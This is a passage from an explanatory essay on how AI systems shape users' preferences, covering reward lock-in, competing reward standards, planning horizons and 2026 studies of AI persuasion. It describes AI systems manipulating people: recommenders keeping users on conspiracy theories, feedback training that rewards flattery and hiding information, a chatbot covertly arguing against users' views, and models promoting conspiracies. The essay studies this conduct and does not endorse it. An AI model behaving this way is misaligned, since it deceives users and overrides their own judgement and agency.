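Maximising the sum of a person's satisfaction at each moment can even favour a change that all of the person's selves oppose. In another example, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self created by influence scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, however, constant inaction scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

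Choosing the higher total because the person ends up happier means assuming that the two selves' scores are on a common scale, which was already doubtful for Aneri and the police officer she might become. It also overrides a judgement that both selves share.

### Serving the preferences a person starts with

An AI that scores every step by a person's initial values has no reason to make him easier to please. This works for Bob if the AI learns his values before he meets any conspiracy theories. If it learns them afterwards, the highest-scoring plan is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to bring him back to them if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his values again every few months might not help, because he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

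An AI system can harm people by locking in their earlier preferences. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it then maximises his approval by those earlier standards, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Maximising a person's initial values can also lead an AI system to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, and each further step of it scores −10 by his new values. An assistant that maximises his initial values will still make him a poet and encourage him to remain one indefinitely. Its objective doesn't reward changing his values,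 which change as a side effect of the life he initially wanted.

The assistant is less clearly wrong at the start, since Derek accepted beforehand that poetry might not make him happy, and helping him begin could be a reasonable way to respect his ambition. The problem is that nothing he later feels or says about being a poet can count as a reason to stop.

### Eight standards for an assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards an AI could maximise, using several examples. In one, an AI personal trainer serves Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. While she is tired, she doesn't want the AI to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's.

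The table shows what the AI would do under each standard if Bob starts with his original values, Diana starts tired, and there are at least three steps.

| Standard | Values that score each step | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Influence | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The same, but the AI looks only one step ahead | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
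| Constrained real-time reward | The same, but the AI must not alter how the person's values develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Influence | Nudge | Encourage until the last step |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
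| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the AI | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to use final reward. But final reward ignores what the person thought earlier, so it rewards the AI for influencing Bob even in a single step, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at +100. The AI encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns and he looks back with approval on his time as a poet.

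Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge finished answers. Such training can reward a model for anything that wins approval by the end, including flattering people and hiding information from them.

Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting the standard change as the person's values would have changed without the AI. It still fails Derek, because he would have gone on longing to be a poet without the AI. It also gives the AI no credit for helping someone reach better values than they would have reached alone. Under constrained real-time reward, the AI may not alter the course of a person's values at all. This protects Derek, but changing how people think is much of the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

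Privileged reward includes Yudkowsky's proposal to follow an idealised self. It works only as well as the values the developers choose, and the AI may still change the person, as it would if the developers chose Derek's ambition. Choosing well is hard when a system influences people in many ways. A social media feed can affect a user's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and a standard that suits one of these may be wrong for another.

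Many people would want the AI to encourage Diana and leave Bob alone. No general standard that uses only the scores and transitions can recommend both, because these are identical in the two cases. The cases must differ in something the model leaves out, such as whether the influence deceives the person or whether they can stop it. Accounts of legitimate value change rely on facts like these.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, gives every reachable self a veto. A plan π is acceptable only if

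EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the values of that self. From the acceptable plans, the AI must choose one that no other acceptable plan improves on for one self without making things worse for another. Bob's original self scores ten steps of influence at −1,000 and ten steps of inaction at 100, so he vetoes the influence. Averaging the selves, as Pettigrew proposes, would instead let a large enough gain for the conspiracy theorist outweigh the loss.

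The rule allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves and the undecided Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. In Bob's and Diana's cases, at least one self objects to each possible intervention, so the rule permits only inaction.

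Under this definition, a self is reachable if any plan open to the AI could produce it, even one nobody would want it to follow. An assistant that could turn Alice into a fanatic who hates medicine would have to give that fanatic a veto over helping her stay healthy. The more ways an AI has to change people, the more selves can object, so the rule may become stricter as systems become more capable.

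Inaction is also hard to define for some systems. A recommender system, for example, has to show its users something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They doubt that any straightforward solution exists but are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends who are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

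### How far ahead the AI plans

Developers can try to limit an AI's influence on people's preferences by changing its planning horizon, the number of steps over which it maximises reward. Researchers have disagreed about whether a short or long horizon is safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an AI that plans two steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes twenty. It also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss, as it does with Bob. But a longer horizon can also reveal harm that appears only later. For example, misleading headlines attract clicks immediately but reduce trust over time, so a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait that a system looking further ahead would avoid.

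One of their constructed examples shows all three effects. Inaction scores 1 at every step. Influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. The first step of influence changes nothing visible by itself.

| Planning horizon | Total from inaction | Total from influence | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Inaction |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Inaction |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
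| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Inaction |

With a horizon of 1, the AI can't change the person's values. With a horizon of 2 to 5 it can, but the losses from influence outweigh the gains. The gains outweigh the losses from 6 to 15, and the losses are larger again from 16. If the benefits of influence last, a long horizon doesn't discourage it in this way. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two sets of values, where a change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average score is higher after influence than it could be without it, maximising real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough.

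Changing a system's horizon can also replace one problem with another. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, but a system with a longer horizon might learn to addict its users.

A system that seems to look only one step ahead may in effect be planning further. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video according to how long it predicted the user's whole session would last. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same strategy as a system that plans for the whole session.

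### How much AI systems change people's minds

Influence always works on Bob. On real people its success varies, and most of the evidence concerns political opinions.

In direct contests, AI systems now persuade better than skilled humans. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. They also raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. Their advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length.

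These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. Participants had four weeks to get used to the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

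In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
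| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues attribute the small effect mainly to a lack of opportunities. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, and the share rose to 60% by the end.

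Rarity can't be the whole explanation. If the 60% who heard about basic income accounted for the entire effect, their attitudes moved by an average of 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A remark at the end of an answer about something else is probably much weaker than a whole conversation on the subject. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that shift remained three weeks later.

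Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds strong results for AI persuasion in studies but little sign of it outside them. An AI trained to influence people could still do better than the covert chatbot if its developers let it raise a topic at any time, though users might notice and leave.

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from changing their fundamental values. A woman who values financial security may oppose basic income because she thinks it would raise prices, then support it after a chatbot convinces her that it wouldn't. This is a derived change, whether or not the chatbot's claims are true. The donations to Save the Children could also reflect a derived change if donors already cared about children and learned how their money would help.

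An experiment on conspiracy theories comes closest to Bob's case. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. Models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard arguments for the theory trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard arguments against it.

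Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, which suggests that the participants had picked up false information rather than a lasting desire to believe in conspiracies. The converted Bob, by contrast, wants the AI to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident of their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that an AI could make them more confident. People can lose confidence in an opinion without changing their values, and doing so may be a sensible response to a good argument.

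Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. The covert chatbot used arguments but hid its aim, so it falls between the two. As with value drift in language models, evidence that an AI had changed people's fundamental values would have to hold across many subjects. The change would also have to persist after people had accurate information and knew about the influence.

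### Governing how preferences develop

If AI systems are bound to affect what people want, developers could try to control how. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging a system by the course a person's preferences take over time. That course should be coherent, based on good information, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection, and it should leave them able to act for themselves.

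The proposal divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's craving for a burger is a short-term want, while her diet is a practical goal that may express how she sees herself. Separating the layers would help an assistant notice that her second request conflicts with a longer-term commitment. It wouldn't always show which layer should take priority, and people who reflect in different ways may endorse different choices. But it would give developers more to measure than whether Alice is satisfied today.

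An assistant can also hold people back by remembering them too well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values V adapt to a changing society while an assistant pulls them towards M, its picture of the values the person has held so far. In the simplest version, with one person and no friends, the values change at these rates:

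change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here E is the set of values that currently works best in the society, w is how fast the person adapts to it, α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the person, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person. If E moves at a constant speed, the person eventually trails it by a constant (α + λ)/(λw) steps.

With w at 0.05 and no pull from the assistant, the delay is 20 steps. It doubles to 40 when α and λ are both 0.1, the values that Tomašev and colleagues use by default, and reaches 120 when α is 0.5 and λ stays at 0.1. Faster updating shortens the delay, which falls from 40 steps to 24 if α stays at 0.1 and λ rises to 0.5.

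They also simulated a sudden change in society. People with a weak pull from their assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted. The second group still kept using their assistants heavily because, in the model, people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. Flattery makes this problem harder to escape by hiding how outdated the assistant has become.

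The results depend on the assumption that people do better the closer their values are to E, so when E moves, an assistant that slows the change in people's values can only do harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. If a society were becoming crueller, the same delay would protect the people in it. The model is therefore good evidence that an assistant with an outdated picture of its user can slow change, but it doesn't establish which changes an assistant should slow.

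Developers already have to give their models some instructions on these matters. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

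What matters to Alice has changed, or seems to have, so this principle alone doesn't settle whether she gets her fast food. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in many of the new examples several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The guidance on memory and human agency suggests a sensible first step: the assistant can remind Alice of her earlier request and ask what has changed. This takes little effort, and her reply may show whether she is just hungry, has heard from her doctor or has reconsidered how she wants to live. But she will answer according to her current preferences, so asking her is a weaker safeguard if her conversations with the assistant helped change them.
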